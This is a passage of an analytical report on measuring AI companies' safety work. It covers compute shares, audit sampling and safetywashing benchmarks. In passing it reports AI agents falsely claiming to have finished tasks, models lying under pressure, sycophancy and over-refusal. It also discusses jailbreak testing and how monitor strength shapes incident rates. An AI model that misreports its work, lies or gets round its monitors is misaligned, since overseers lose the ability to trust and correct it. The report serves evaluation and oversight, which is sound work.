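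Anthropic called these figures conservative, with some justification. When work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, explains that the company also left out the compute that runs its safety classifiers. Both choices make the safety share smaller.

Anthropic calculated the share using only research compute as the total, which makes it larger than if the total had included the chips that serve customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that research, training and internal use account for roughly two-thirds of Anthropic's compute bill. If chip-hours in July were split the same way as spending, 6% of research compute would be about 4% of all compute.

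News outlets disagreed about what the 12% measured. The Indian Express, IT之家 and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describe it as the safety share within AI-driven research. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives a range of 6% to 12% depending on the type of research. This fits the same reading, although Ghaffary describes the safety research too narrowly, as "safety monitoring". Only EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, published five weeks later, treats the 12% as the share of research compute that AI-driven research used, which would have nothing to do with safety. The first reading is very probably right, because four outlets gave it or something close to it and only one did not.

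If safety received 12% of the compute for AI-driven research and 6% of all Anthropic's research compute, then AI-driven research used at most half of the total, since 12% of anything more than half would exceed 6% of the total. If it used a quarter, the safety share of the remaining research was 4%. Safety therefore made up a larger share of the research done by AI than of the research done by people. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. The 12% is mildly reassuring on that question, but it measures chip-hours, not how fast either kind of research advanced.

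The figures cover only 13 to 20 July, and a single week can be misleading because training runs are so large. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute on research in an ordinary week, including 6 on safety, and its safety staff do the same work every week. If a run that needed 60 units ends and the company moves those chips to serving customers, research falls to 40 units and the safety share rises to 15%. If the company instead starts an extra run that needs 50 units, the share falls to 4%.

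A company that measures its computing use every week could publish only its best week. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, and 6% would be an unlikely figure to choose for publicity. Still, it published the figure two months after the week it measured, which left time to choose among weeks. A company can remove this doubt by naming its sample weeks in advance or reporting a quarterly average.

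Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures. It also wrote that it would expect the numbers to change if companies coordinated on pacing. Outsiders can test this. If the companies reach an agreement and Anthropic still spends 6% of its research compute on safety a year later, it should have to explain what it did with the extra time.

Anthropic also warned that a low share of compute need not mean little effort. According to IT之家, its reason was that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. Business Today adds that some safety research relies more on human expertise. This must be true of much of the work. Someone who spends a month reading transcripts to find out why a model lied may use very few chips, while one large training run can occupy tens of thousands.

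Yet a company that was giving its safety teams too little compute could also say that safety work needs fewer chips. Leike's team was short of compute, so at least some safety researchers want more than they get. Staff numbers would help to tell the two situations apart. If 15% of researchers work on safety and use 6% of the compute, their work may need fewer chips.

Better still, a company could publish how much compute its safety teams asked for, how much they received and how long they waited, with the same figures for capability teams. If safety teams received 6% of the company's compute, lack of chips is probably their main problem if they asked for 20%, but not if they asked for 7%. Teams that expect a refusal may ask for less, so an outside evaluator should also ask them privately which experiments they gave up on.

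### Logging every chip-hour

Regular reports on all of a company's compute, using the same method as its rivals, would be much more informative than one week's percentage. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposed such reports in November under the name Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures. The main aim is to let a company prove that it has slowed its capability research, but the same figures would show how much compute goes to other research, including safety.

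The company first logs every job that runs on its chips. For a research job, it records the owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and the data. For a customer's request, it records the account, the model, the number of tokens, and whether the company later uses the result in training. It also keeps the text, unless it has promised the customer not to. Each research job is linked to the AI agent that started it and to any further jobs that the research job started. The Indian Express notes that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on research and engineering at any one time in August. Without these links, an auditor would find thousands of experiments and be unable to tell what they were for.

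The next step is to convert chip-hours to a common unit. Companies use several generations of chips from different makers, and a new chip can do many times as much work in an hour as an old one. Dean and Larsen suggest converting all chip-hours to hours on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Suppose the safety teams use 100 hours on old chips, each equal to 0.4 H100-hours, and the capability teams use 100 hours on new chips, each equal to 2.5. Both use the same number of raw hours, but the safety teams get only 40 of the 290 H100-hours, or 14%. A company could therefore keep a promise about raw chip-hours by giving its safety teams the oldest chips.

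No conversion ratio is perfect, because one chip may be twice as fast as another at training but only slightly faster at answering customers. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their ratios, so that readers can at least see whether a change in a share of computing power came from a change in the ratios.

The company then uses both AI and people to sort the converted hours. It separates capabilities work from everything else and estimates how much compute was idle, for example because machines were broken, held in reserve or not yet in use. Business Today reports that Anthropic has acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to evaluate work that AI produced. A similar risk arises if the company's own model decides which jobs count as capabilities work, so people should check a sample of its decisions.

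The company then publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks. The report gives the allocation, the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a sample of perhaps 30 research projects that the company did not count as capabilities work. The company picks these at random, giving projects that used more compute a greater chance of selection.

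Finally, an outside auditor verifies the report. Every kind of disclosure raises the separate problems of who the auditor should be and what should happen to a company that lies.

### When in doubt, count it as capability

Classifying compute is the hardest step. Dean and Larsen count compute as capabilities compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. That covers experiments with algorithms and data, producing training data, training stronger models, and any internal use of AI that supports these. They admit they can't define the category crisply, but they think the exact line matters less than making sure a company can't use "non-capabilities" compute to make its models much more capable.

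A definition this wide will put many harmless projects in the capabilities group (false positives). There are good reasons to prefer these errors to the false negatives of a narrower definition, under which companies would report more capabilities research as something else.

If a limit applies to capabilities research, every team has a reason to describe its work as something else, and companies under pressure will classify borderline projects that way. A strict default counteracts this by counting any project that could make the models more capable as capabilities research. It is also easier to apply, because an auditor only has to ask whether the project could have that effect. Under a main-purpose rule, like the one statisticians use for research budgets, the auditor would have to judge why the company ran the project, and motives are hard to judge.

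An auditor also does more harm by wrongly accepting a large training experiment as safety work than by wrongly counting a harmless project as capabilities research. Miscounting the harmless project uses up some of the company's limit, and the company can appeal. Accepting the training experiment lets the company speed up while everyone believes it has slowed down, and its rivals may slow down for nothing.

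But a serious drawback of the strict default is that it could lead companies to cut training that makes their models safer. Suppose a company may use only 20% of its compute for capabilities, and training on human feedback counts toward that limit. The company then has to split that 20% between this training and work whose only purpose is to make its models stronger. If it wanted to stay ahead, it might well cut the feedback training first.

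Read literally, the definition would also put almost everything in the capabilities group. If researchers learn why a model hides its mistakes, somebody can use the finding to build a model that makes fewer of them. Dean and Larsen seem to recognise this, because elsewhere they describe non-capabilities research as work with *minimal* effects on capabilities, which is a looser test than no effect. A company and its auditor would have to agree on what "minimal" means before the first report, and the safety share could depend heavily on their answer.

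Such wording can affect Anthropic's figure. The Indian Express says that Anthropic counted compute as capability work if it advanced safety and capability *equally*. Under that rule, a project that mainly served safety but helped capability a little might have counted as safety work, whereas under Dean and Larsen's wide definition it would count as capability work. IT之家 says more broadly that Anthropic left out work that promoted both. If The Indian Express has the rule right, a stricter auditor might have arrived at less than 6%.

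### One disclosure and several safety shares

The table shows an example company from Dean and Larsen's report, first as it might operate today and then after it has shifted compute away from capabilities research. The small amount of customer use that feeds into training has its own row so that each column adds up to 100%. The 1% in the second column follows from the report's total of 20% for all capabilities compute.

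| Use of compute | Today | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

If all the "other research" is safety research, the company can give at least three honest answers about its safety share today:

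- Safety research is 4% of all compute.
- It is 4 ÷ (64 + 4), or 5.9%, of research compute.
- Safety research and classifiers together are 8 ÷ (64 + 4 + 4), or 11.1%, of the compute for research and classifiers.

The 5.9% figure is the closest match to Anthropic's method, and it happens to be almost the same as Anthropic's 6%. The 11.1% figure isn't comparable to Anthropic's 12%, because Anthropic left out its classifiers.

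In this calculation, "other research" means only work that does little for capabilities. It could include a study of how people use chatbots at work, which isn't safety research under most definitions. To find the safety share, a reader needs the company to divide this group again, or at least to show the descriptions of the sampled projects.

After the shift, the safety share of research rises from 5.9% to 11 ÷ (19 + 11), or 37%. That would exceed the one-third target that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues proposed for research budgets, if that target applied to compute. Most of the rise comes from doing less capabilities research. The share would have tripled to 17% with no additional safety compute if the company had cut capabilities research to 19% and left safety research at 4%.

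As with money, readers therefore need the amount as well as the share. A company that doesn't want competitors to know how many chips it has can publish an index of the amount instead, with the first report set at 100. In the example, the index would rise from 100 to 275 if the company's total compute stayed the same.

The table also shows where the compute taken from capabilities goes. Capabilities research and the customer data that feeds training lose 46 points between them. Customers gain 32 of those points, while safety research and classifiers gain 7 each, so about 70% of the freed compute goes to work that brings in revenue. This would be a fairly comfortable sacrifice for a company that is short of chips to serve its users, as Anthropic was in June. The company might support such a plan for safety or for sales, and outsiders could not tell which from the decision to shift compute.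 They would learn more from what it did with the 14 points for safety, because it could have sold those too.

Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest a similar shift in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. If automated AI research passes a danger threshold, they would move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. They are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, so they would prepare for pacing now without committing to it.

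Gan's model raises the opposite possibility, that compute for safety should come from customers. In Gan's baseline, a company running at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, and moving compute from customers to early safety research lowers that chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested, which also cuts capabilities research, lowers it by at most one more percentage point. If that were true of a real company, it could achieve nearly all of the reduction in risk without slowing its capabilities research.

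However, Gan assumes that extra compute reliably produces safety knowledge. If Anthropic is right that some safety research depends more on people, extra compute would produce less knowledge, and the time gained by slowing down would be worth more. Gan also finds that cutting capabilities research gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each new capability arrives. A company that takes compute for safety from its customers' share and leaves capabilities research alone may be following Gan's reasoning, or it may just want to keep its pace. When it explains its reasons, it should say how much it thinks compute can achieve.

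### What a sample of 30 projects can catch

The random sample of projects is the part of the proposal most relevant to safetywashing, because it lets outsiders see which projects a company has been calling non-capabilities research.

The company draws the sample in proportion to compute so that the auditor is more likely to check large projects. Suppose this group has 1,000 projects, and one mislabelled project uses 20% of the group's compute. If the auditor gave every project the same chance, 30 picks would find the mislabelled one only about 3% of the time. If the auditor in effect picks chip-hours at random and looks up the projects they belong to, each pick has a 20% chance of finding it.

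The chance that all 30 picks miss is then 0.8^30, or about 0.1%. The same calculation holds if the mislabelled 20% is spread over many projects. If only 5% of the compute is mislabelled, the chance of missing it is 0.95^30, or about 21%. Checking 30 projects is therefore enough to catch large exaggerations, but not to catch small ones reliably.

With a fresh sample every two weeks, the chance of missing a steady 5% rate falls to about 5% after two reports and 1% after three. Frequent small audits are therefore better than one large annual audit, which would also give staff eleven months to tidy up their records.

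An auditor who finds nothing wrong in 30 picks can say with 95% confidence that less than about 10% of the group's compute is mislabelled. In the example company, that is less than about 0.4% of all compute, because the group makes up 4% of the total.

All these figures assume that the auditor recognises a mislabelled project when it comes up. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the chance of missing a 5% problem in one report rises from 21% to 47%. Repeated audits don't help if the auditor misunderstands the same kind of project every time. Whether the auditor recognises a mislabelled project will depend largely on how the company describes it. "Research on model reliability" could be nearly anything, but a paragraph on the experiment, the model, the result and the teams that used the result would give the auditor specific claims to challenge. The auditor should also be able to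 look at the code and ask the capability teams whether they found the work useful.

### Compute outside the log

The sample covers only the research that a company reports as non-capabilities work, so it misses capabilities research that the company has recorded under customers or idle machines, or left out of the log. Dean and Larsen worry most about misclassified work and compute held elsewhere, such as on another organisation's chips. They think both can arise without anyone intending to deceive. A manager whose bonus depends on a low capabilities figure may honestly come to see a borderline project as safety work, and a team that rents machines through a partner may not think of them as the company's compute.

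Dean and Larsen would have each company state explicitly that it isn't doing these things. An executive who left out a partner's chips would then be making a false statement, and they expect this would lead boards to check their own companies more carefully. Auditors can also compare the log with other records, such as invoices. If a company pays for 100,000 chips, its log for two weeks should add up to about 33.6 million chip-hours, including idle time. But the company's invoices don't cover chips that somebody else paid for.

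Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even under that pressure, but nobody has yet built such a system.

If the 6% refers to all compute, the error is larger than the 4% that the example company uses for safety research. How much this affects the safety share depends on where the error is. Suppose the company has hidden capabilities research equal to 6% of its compute in its figure for customer use. The true safety share of research would then be 4 ÷ (64 + 4 + 6), or 5.4%, instead of the reported 5.9%. Few people would change their opinion of the company over that difference. An error of the same size within the safety research would matter a great deal, but the sample of 30 projects should catch it.

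The error matters more for a claim about pacing. A company that says it has cut capabilities compute to 20% might be at 26%, which is 30% more than it reports. That difference would matter a great deal to rivals who had agreed to the same limit.

In the blog version of the proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean say that they published quickly because the matter was urgent, and that they are not very confident in any particular detail. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself extremely fast, by a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough.

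Companies can start publishing how much computing power they spend on safety before they agree on a cap. Fortnightly figures would show whether safety teams keep their compute in the weeks before a big launch, when every team wants more chips.

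## Measuring whether safety work makes AI safer or only more capable

A company can give its safety teams plenty of money and chips and still end up with models that are mainly more capable. Researchers usually check whether the work made the models safer by using *benchmarks*, standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. But in a 2024 paper, Ren, Basart and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined mostly track capability. The paper also gave "safetywashing" its newer sense of capability progress presented as safety progress.

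The strongest models in that study included Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which are far weaker than the leading models of 2026. But later work has built on the study's central idea and mostly supports it.

### How the 2024 study compared safety with capability

Ren and colleagues first measured general ability. They collected the results of 26 chat models trained to follow instructions on twelve ordinary tests of maths, medicine, common sense and similar subjects. They rescaled the results so that every test had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, because otherwise the tests with the widest spread of scores would have counted most.

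They then combined the twelve results into one *capability score* by *principal component analysis*. If there were only two tests, each model could be plotted as a point on a graph. If strong models do well on both tests, the points form a long, sloping cloud. The first principal component is the line along the length of the cloud, the direction in which the models differ most, and a model's score is its position on that line. When the scores on the two tests are rescaled and rise together, the method gives each test a weight of about 0.71. A model that is 1 standard deviation above average on one test and 0.5 above on the other scores 0.71 × 1 + 0.71 × 0.5, or about 1.06.

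The calculation is the same with twelve tests, but the weights differ from test to test. The resulting single score accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models, so models that did well on one test usually did well on the others.

Finally, the researchers correlated each safety benchmark with the capability score across the same models, after arranging every safety scale so that higher meant safer. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares only how the two measures rank the models. It is 1 if the rankings are the same, −1 if they are opposite and around 0 if they are unrelated.

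Suppose five models, from most to least capable, are A, B, C, D and E, and a safety benchmark ranks them A, B, D, C, E. The rank correlation is 1 − 6S ÷ (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. C and D have each moved by one place, so S is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.9. Squaring this gives 0.81, so the safety ranks share 81% of their variation with the capability ranks. The other 19% reflects everything else, including the developer's safety work and luck.

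The table gives some of the study's results.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
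| Human jailbreaks | Resists tricks that people use to get harmful answers | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids ruthless behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so the first four benchmarks were no more distinct from capability than ordinary capability tests were from each other. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low. The WMDP result is unsurprising, since models that know more in general also know more about weapons.

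A benchmark's topic did not reliably indicate how strongly its scores correlated with capability. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern morality, but ETHICS tests whether a model knows what is right, while MACHIAVELLI tests how it behaves. The correlation also depended on which score was used. A well-calibrated model is right on, for example, 70% of the questions where it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while the root mean squared calibration error had a correlation of 0.20. The Brier score adds the calibration error to a second quantity that shrinks as a model gets more answers right, so a more accurate model can get a better Brier score without being better calibrated.

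Companies have misused such scores. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes some questions whose answers are clear from the text, but only for contrast with the ambiguous ones. Scores on these clear questions had a correlation of 0.77 with capability, yet Google DeepMind reported them as a safety result.

### What later studies added

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing agree. Capability benchmarks mostly agreed, but safety benchmarks on refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often agreed only weakly, and some pairs ranked the models in nearly unrelated or opposite orders. A word like "bias" covers several different faults, so weak agreement doesn't make these bad tests, but a company that reports one bias score has said little about the other faults.

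Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. In one BBQ question, a man and a woman often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might pick the man because of a stereotype, or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model. The overall findings held for models released both before and after October 2024.

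Researchers can design tests that separate safety from capability. TruthfulQA rewards a model for knowing more facts. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is designed to measure honesty instead. The researchers asked each model a factual question several times in neutral terms and treated a consistent answer as its belief. Then they gave it a task that created pressure to state something false, and counted its statement as a lie if it contradicted that belief. Across 27 models, the correlation with training compute was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty. The scoring may explain some of this difference, because a model with no consistent belief can't lie on this test, and weaker models probably have fewer consistent beliefs.

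Resistance to attack also seems to be largely separate from capability. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that capability accounts for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks in a public competition. The institute thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort companies put into them. This makes resistance to attack useful for judging whether a stated safety reason is the real one, because a company can't expect to improve it just by making a model bigger.

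### Reporting the gain that capability does not predict

A company can subtract the improvement that capability would have predicted. Suppose that, across earlier models, scores on a safety benchmark have followed the line 40 + 5 × capability score:

| | Capability score | Predicted safety | Actual safety | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2 | 50 | 53 | +3 |
| New model | 4 | 60 | 69 | +9 |

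The safety score rose by 16 points. The gain in capability predicts 10 of those points, and the company should report the other 6 separately. It should also report how far models' safety scores usually fall from the line that predicts safety from capability. If they are typically 4 points above or below it, and these errors are independent, the difference between two models would typically vary by about √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 points. The extra 6 points would then be only weak evidence that the safety work succeeded.

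Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, used a similar adjustment on benchmarks for AI agents. They removed the part of each safety ranking that general knowledge predicted and checked whether the remainders agreed. For AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, and a separate jailbreak test, the remainders correlated at 0.72 across 19 models. The 95% interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, but the result suggests that the remainders can be more than noise.

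The adjustment accounts only for the capabilities that the capability measure covers. Wang and colleagues used two knowledge tests and warned that these leave out planning and tool use. If a new model improved only at planning, and this raised its safety score, the method would wrongly attribute the gain to safety work. A company could therefore make its safety work look more effective by choosing a narrow capability measure.

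A broad index that somebody else maintains would be better, such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Companies have begun to publish their *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's figures on 4 December, a month after OpenAI published its own. But pretraining loss does not reflect the later stage in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems, so a company that reported only loss could leave out much of its capability gain.

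### Three objections

A benchmark whose scores rise with capability can still measure real safety. For example, a model that knows which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed gives safer advice than one that doesn't. Ren and colleagues can accept this, because their argument is that bigger models will probably improve on such a benchmark anyway, so safety researchers should work on problems that size won't solve. Anyone judging a company's motives has a further reason to discount the improvement, because the company would have achieved it even if it cared only about capability. A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good either, since a benchmark that scored models by tossing a coin would have a correlation near zero.

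An objection that is harder to answer is that comparing different models doesn't show what a particular method does. The companies that train the strongest models may also have the largest safety teams. Their safety work would then produce some of the correlation, and subtracting the predicted gain would deny them credit for that work.

An experiment on a single model avoids this problem. Suppose Ferrant, the fictional company with the hacking model, has a new method to stop its agents from claiming that they finished a task when they didn't. It trains two copies of the same model, one with the method and one without. The copy trained without it makes false claims on 11% of impossible tasks and scores 150 on a capability index. The copy trained with it makes them on 5% and scores 149, so greater capability can't explain the improvement.

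Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep making this kind of comparison once a benchmark becomes popular, because it is much easier to raise the score with a stronger model. They point to research on how well models cope with corrupted data, where early work used scores that adjusted for capability but later researchers gradually stopped using them. This concern is a good reason to ask companies for the experiment, but it doesn't justify rejecting the experiment when they provide it.

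The third objection, which has strong evidence behind it, is that the result depends on which models are in the sample. In the 2024 study, resistance to human jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.31 with capability among chat models, but −0.79 among base models, which lack the extra training to follow instructions. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, the correlation changed sign, from −0.37 for chat models to 0.31 for base models.

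Small samples make this worse. Wang and colleagues at first found an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. Random samples of seven from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction about a quarter of the time. A company that chose its own seven models could therefore find almost any relationship it wanted. It should list the models it used and show how much the result changes when it leaves out each developer's models in turn.

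### From money spent to harm avoided

Benchmarks are only one kind of measure. The table orders the main kinds from what a company puts into safety to the results it gets.

| Measure | Examples | What it can show about purpose | How a company can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Staff, money, compute | The company used resources that it could have used elsewhere | Relabel existing work |
| Activities | Tests run, papers published, launches delayed | Staff did the work, and perhaps it changed a decision | Run easy tests, or announce an early launch date and then "delay" it |
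| The company's own results | Incident rates, benchmark scores | The work achieved something that a bigger model would not have | Change what counts as an incident, or train for the benchmark |
| Outsiders' results | Time that experts need to break the safeguards | The same, with less need to trust the company | Strengthen only what outsiders test, or restrict what they publish |

The higher rungs are better evidence of safety, but not always of purpose. A company might build excellent safeguards because its customers insist on them. An expensive delay is stronger evidence of its priorities, if a safety test caused the delay. The most persuasive case would combine several rungs. The company would have given up something valuable for work that customers weren't asking for, and the work would have improved a result that greater capability tends to worsen. Removing knowledge about weapons from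 a model could qualify, although fear of lawsuits would explain it too.

Counts of activities are the easiest measures to inflate. A company can run 10,000 tests that its model was certain to pass. It can also count every paper from its safety team as safety research. Ren and colleagues complain that people often treat work as safety research merely because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it. The number of tests that changed a decision is much more informative than the number of tests run.

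Incident rates are weaker evidence than they seem because they depend on the monitor. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors blocked 1 in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by its AI agents. If Anthropic switched to a weaker monitor that blocked half as many, the rate would fall to 1 in 94,000 even though the agents behaved no better. The rate would also fall if the company began counting more routine decisions. To make the rate easier to interpret, staff could plant known violations and publish how many the monitor catches. If it caught 80 out of 100, and none of its other blocks were false alarms, the true rate would be nearer 1 in 37,600.

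A useless or incompetent model can score well on a safety benchmark. In R-Judge, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are. The main score, F1, combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them, and 52.7% of its warnings are correct, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527, or 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that this beat five of the 21 models they scored. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of 18 models on that test and also the second-weakest on a science test.

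Refusal rates can mislead in the same way. A model could avoid helping criminals by refusing every request, but then it would help no one. In tests by Desai and colleagues, models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a company should always publish both refusal rates.

Even an honestly obtained safety score may have little to do with actual harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly on pass rates and 81% covered only risks that their designers had already defined. They suggest multiplying a model's failure rate on each kind of request by how often people make that kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. Hateful or toxic requests were also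 more common, at 0.14% of real queries against 0.05% for self-harm. Despite the similar refusal rates, the expected failures therefore come to about 7 per 100,000 queries for hateful or toxic requests and 1 for self-harm, though a single failure over self-harm could do far more damage.

Tests by outsiders avoid some of these problems. AISI looked for *universal jailbreaks*, methods that get past a model's safeguards on many kinds of harmful request. Its experts needed 10 minutes to find one for one system, and more than 7 hours for another system released six months later. That is a real improvement, which the second system's developer could not have produced by changing a definition. But both tests covered biological misuse, which companies guard against especially well, and AISI often broke safeguards on other subjects much faster. Companies may also control what outsiders can say, as Anthropic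 did by removing evidence from METR's November assessment.

### A procedure for companies

Companies can prevent much of this gaming by following four steps, and Ferrant's work on false claims shows how.

1. Name the measure before the work starts. Ferrant writes down that it will count false claims on 1,000 impossible tasks, and gives the dated note to its law firm. If it instead tried 20 unrelated measures afterwards, each with a 5% chance of improving by luck, the chance that at least one would look better is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. It also names a second measure to catch cheating, which is how often the model says it failed at a task that it finished. Otherwise a model that always reported failure would get a perfect score. An outside tester keeps some of the tasks secret, so that Ferrant can't train on them. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues held back 500 of their 1,500 examples for a similar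 reason.

2. Report capability gains beside safety gains. Ferrant publishes the results for both copies of the model, including the small loss of capability. When it releases a stronger model, it gives the total change in safety, the change that capability predicts and the remainder. If the method had made the model both more honest and much more capable, Ferrant should call it dual-purpose work.

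3. Publish failures. If the method doesn't work, Ferrant says so in the same place and at the same length as it would have reported a success. Wang and colleagues set a good example by publishing the trade-off that disappeared. They also admitted that nobody had independently dated their notes and that they had planned later stages after seeing earlier results, so they called all their analyses exploratory.

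4. Keep the definition fixed from year to year. Sooner or later nearly every model will pass Ferrant's test, and the company will need a harder one. It should then run both tests for at least a year and try the new one on its older models, which it can do if it has kept them. Suppose false claims fall from 5% to 2% on the old test, but the new test gives 9% for last year's model and 8% for this year's. Ferrant should publish all four figures, because the old test alone would make a small improvement look like a large one.

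## Announcing a decision that also benefits the organisation

A company can keep an honest decision record and measure its safety work well, but most people will only see its announcement. If the decision also makes money, the company has to choose whether to mention that. Its press office may fear that mentioning profit will make the safety reason look false. Psychologists have tested whether this happens, mainly with stories about oil and tobacco companies, and their results conflict. On balance, the results give a company some reason to mention the profit. A better reason is that readers can't judge the decision without knowing that the company profits from it.

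### Experiments on admitting self-interest

Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier published an early experiment in 2003 with 160 students at an American university. According to *Coming Clean* (Coppock, 2003), the students read about companies that supported good causes. One was a software company that encouraged its employees to teach people to use computers. In one version the company hoped only to ease a social problem, and in another it also hoped to sell more software.

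Forehand and Grier found that when a company's own interest was easy to see, students rated the company lower if it mentioned only the public benefit. Admitting the interest did not seem to lower the rating. They concluded that people object less to a company gaining from a good deed than to its hiding the gain. But among students who had not noticed the company's interest, an admission lowered the rating.

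Terwel (2009), in *Origins and consequences of public trust*, studied energy companies that wanted to capture carbon dioxide and store it underground. In one experiment, 51 Dutch students read two arguments for the technology from a group of industrial organisations, then rated their trust in the group from 1 to 7. Average trust was 2.84 after two environmental arguments, 3.84 after two economic ones and 4.10 after one of each. The gap between 2.84 and 4.10 is about 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large, but only about 17 students read each combination of arguments.

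Another of Terwel's experiments, with 78 students, included environmental groups as well as industry. Students trusted an organisation more when its argument matched the motive they already expected it to have (4.12 against 3.55), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. So an economic argument suits an oil company because people already think oil companies want money, not because economic arguments are more convincing in themselves.

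The likely mechanism is that readers guess why the company acted and compare their guess with the announcement. If the announcement omits an obvious gain to the company, they suspect the company is hiding it and trust the rest of the announcement less. In the experiment with 78 students, the match between argument and motive made no further difference to trust once Terwel accounted for how honest the organisations seemed.

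This discounting can be sensible. Suppose, for illustration, that a frank company admits an obvious gain 80% of the time and an evasive one does so 20% of the time. The evasive company is then four times as likely to stay silent about the gain.

Terwel thinks this happened to Shell in 1995, when it wanted to sink Brent Spar, a disused oil storage structure, in the deep sea. Shell argued that the environmental risk was negligible. Greenpeace pointed out how much cheaper the plan was than disposal on land, and public opposition forced Shell to find an alternative. Terwel also thinks that sinking the structure was probably the better option, and that people would have accepted it more readily if Shell had admitted the saving. That may be true, but Greenpeace also told people that the plan was highly risky, and admitting the saving would not have answered that claim.

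### A failed replication and a contrary result

De Vries, Terwel and colleagues ran three similar experiments in *Sustainability or profitability?* (2015). A fictional oil company invested in carbon capture and said it was doing so either for the environment or for profit. Participants rated how much they thought the company was greenwashing, on a scale from 1 to 7. Løhre, Høstaker and Hoprekstad repeated the second experiment in Norway, following a plan registered in advance, in *Profit Motives, Environmental Motives, and Perceived Corporate Greenwashing Revisited* (2024).

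The effect size in the table is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. Researchers usually call an effect size of 0.8 large.

| Experiment | Participants | Suspicion after environmental motive | Suspicion after profit motive | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Vries, first | 57 (including a group given no motive) | 5.50 | 3.56 | 1.26 |
| De Vries, second | 46 | 4.96 | 3.65 | 0.98 |
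| De Vries, third | 54 | 5.17 | 3.43 | 1.43 |
| Norwegian replication | About 175 | 4.30 | 4.41 | −0.09 |

The replication found practically no effect, with a 95% interval from −0.38 to 0.21. Løhre and colleagues also tested a construction company and a statement that gave both motives, which brought the total to 516 participants. Suspicion hardly varied, but people liked a company about half a point less when it gave only profit as its motive than when it gave only the environment. They liked a company that gave both motives about as much as one that gave only the environment.

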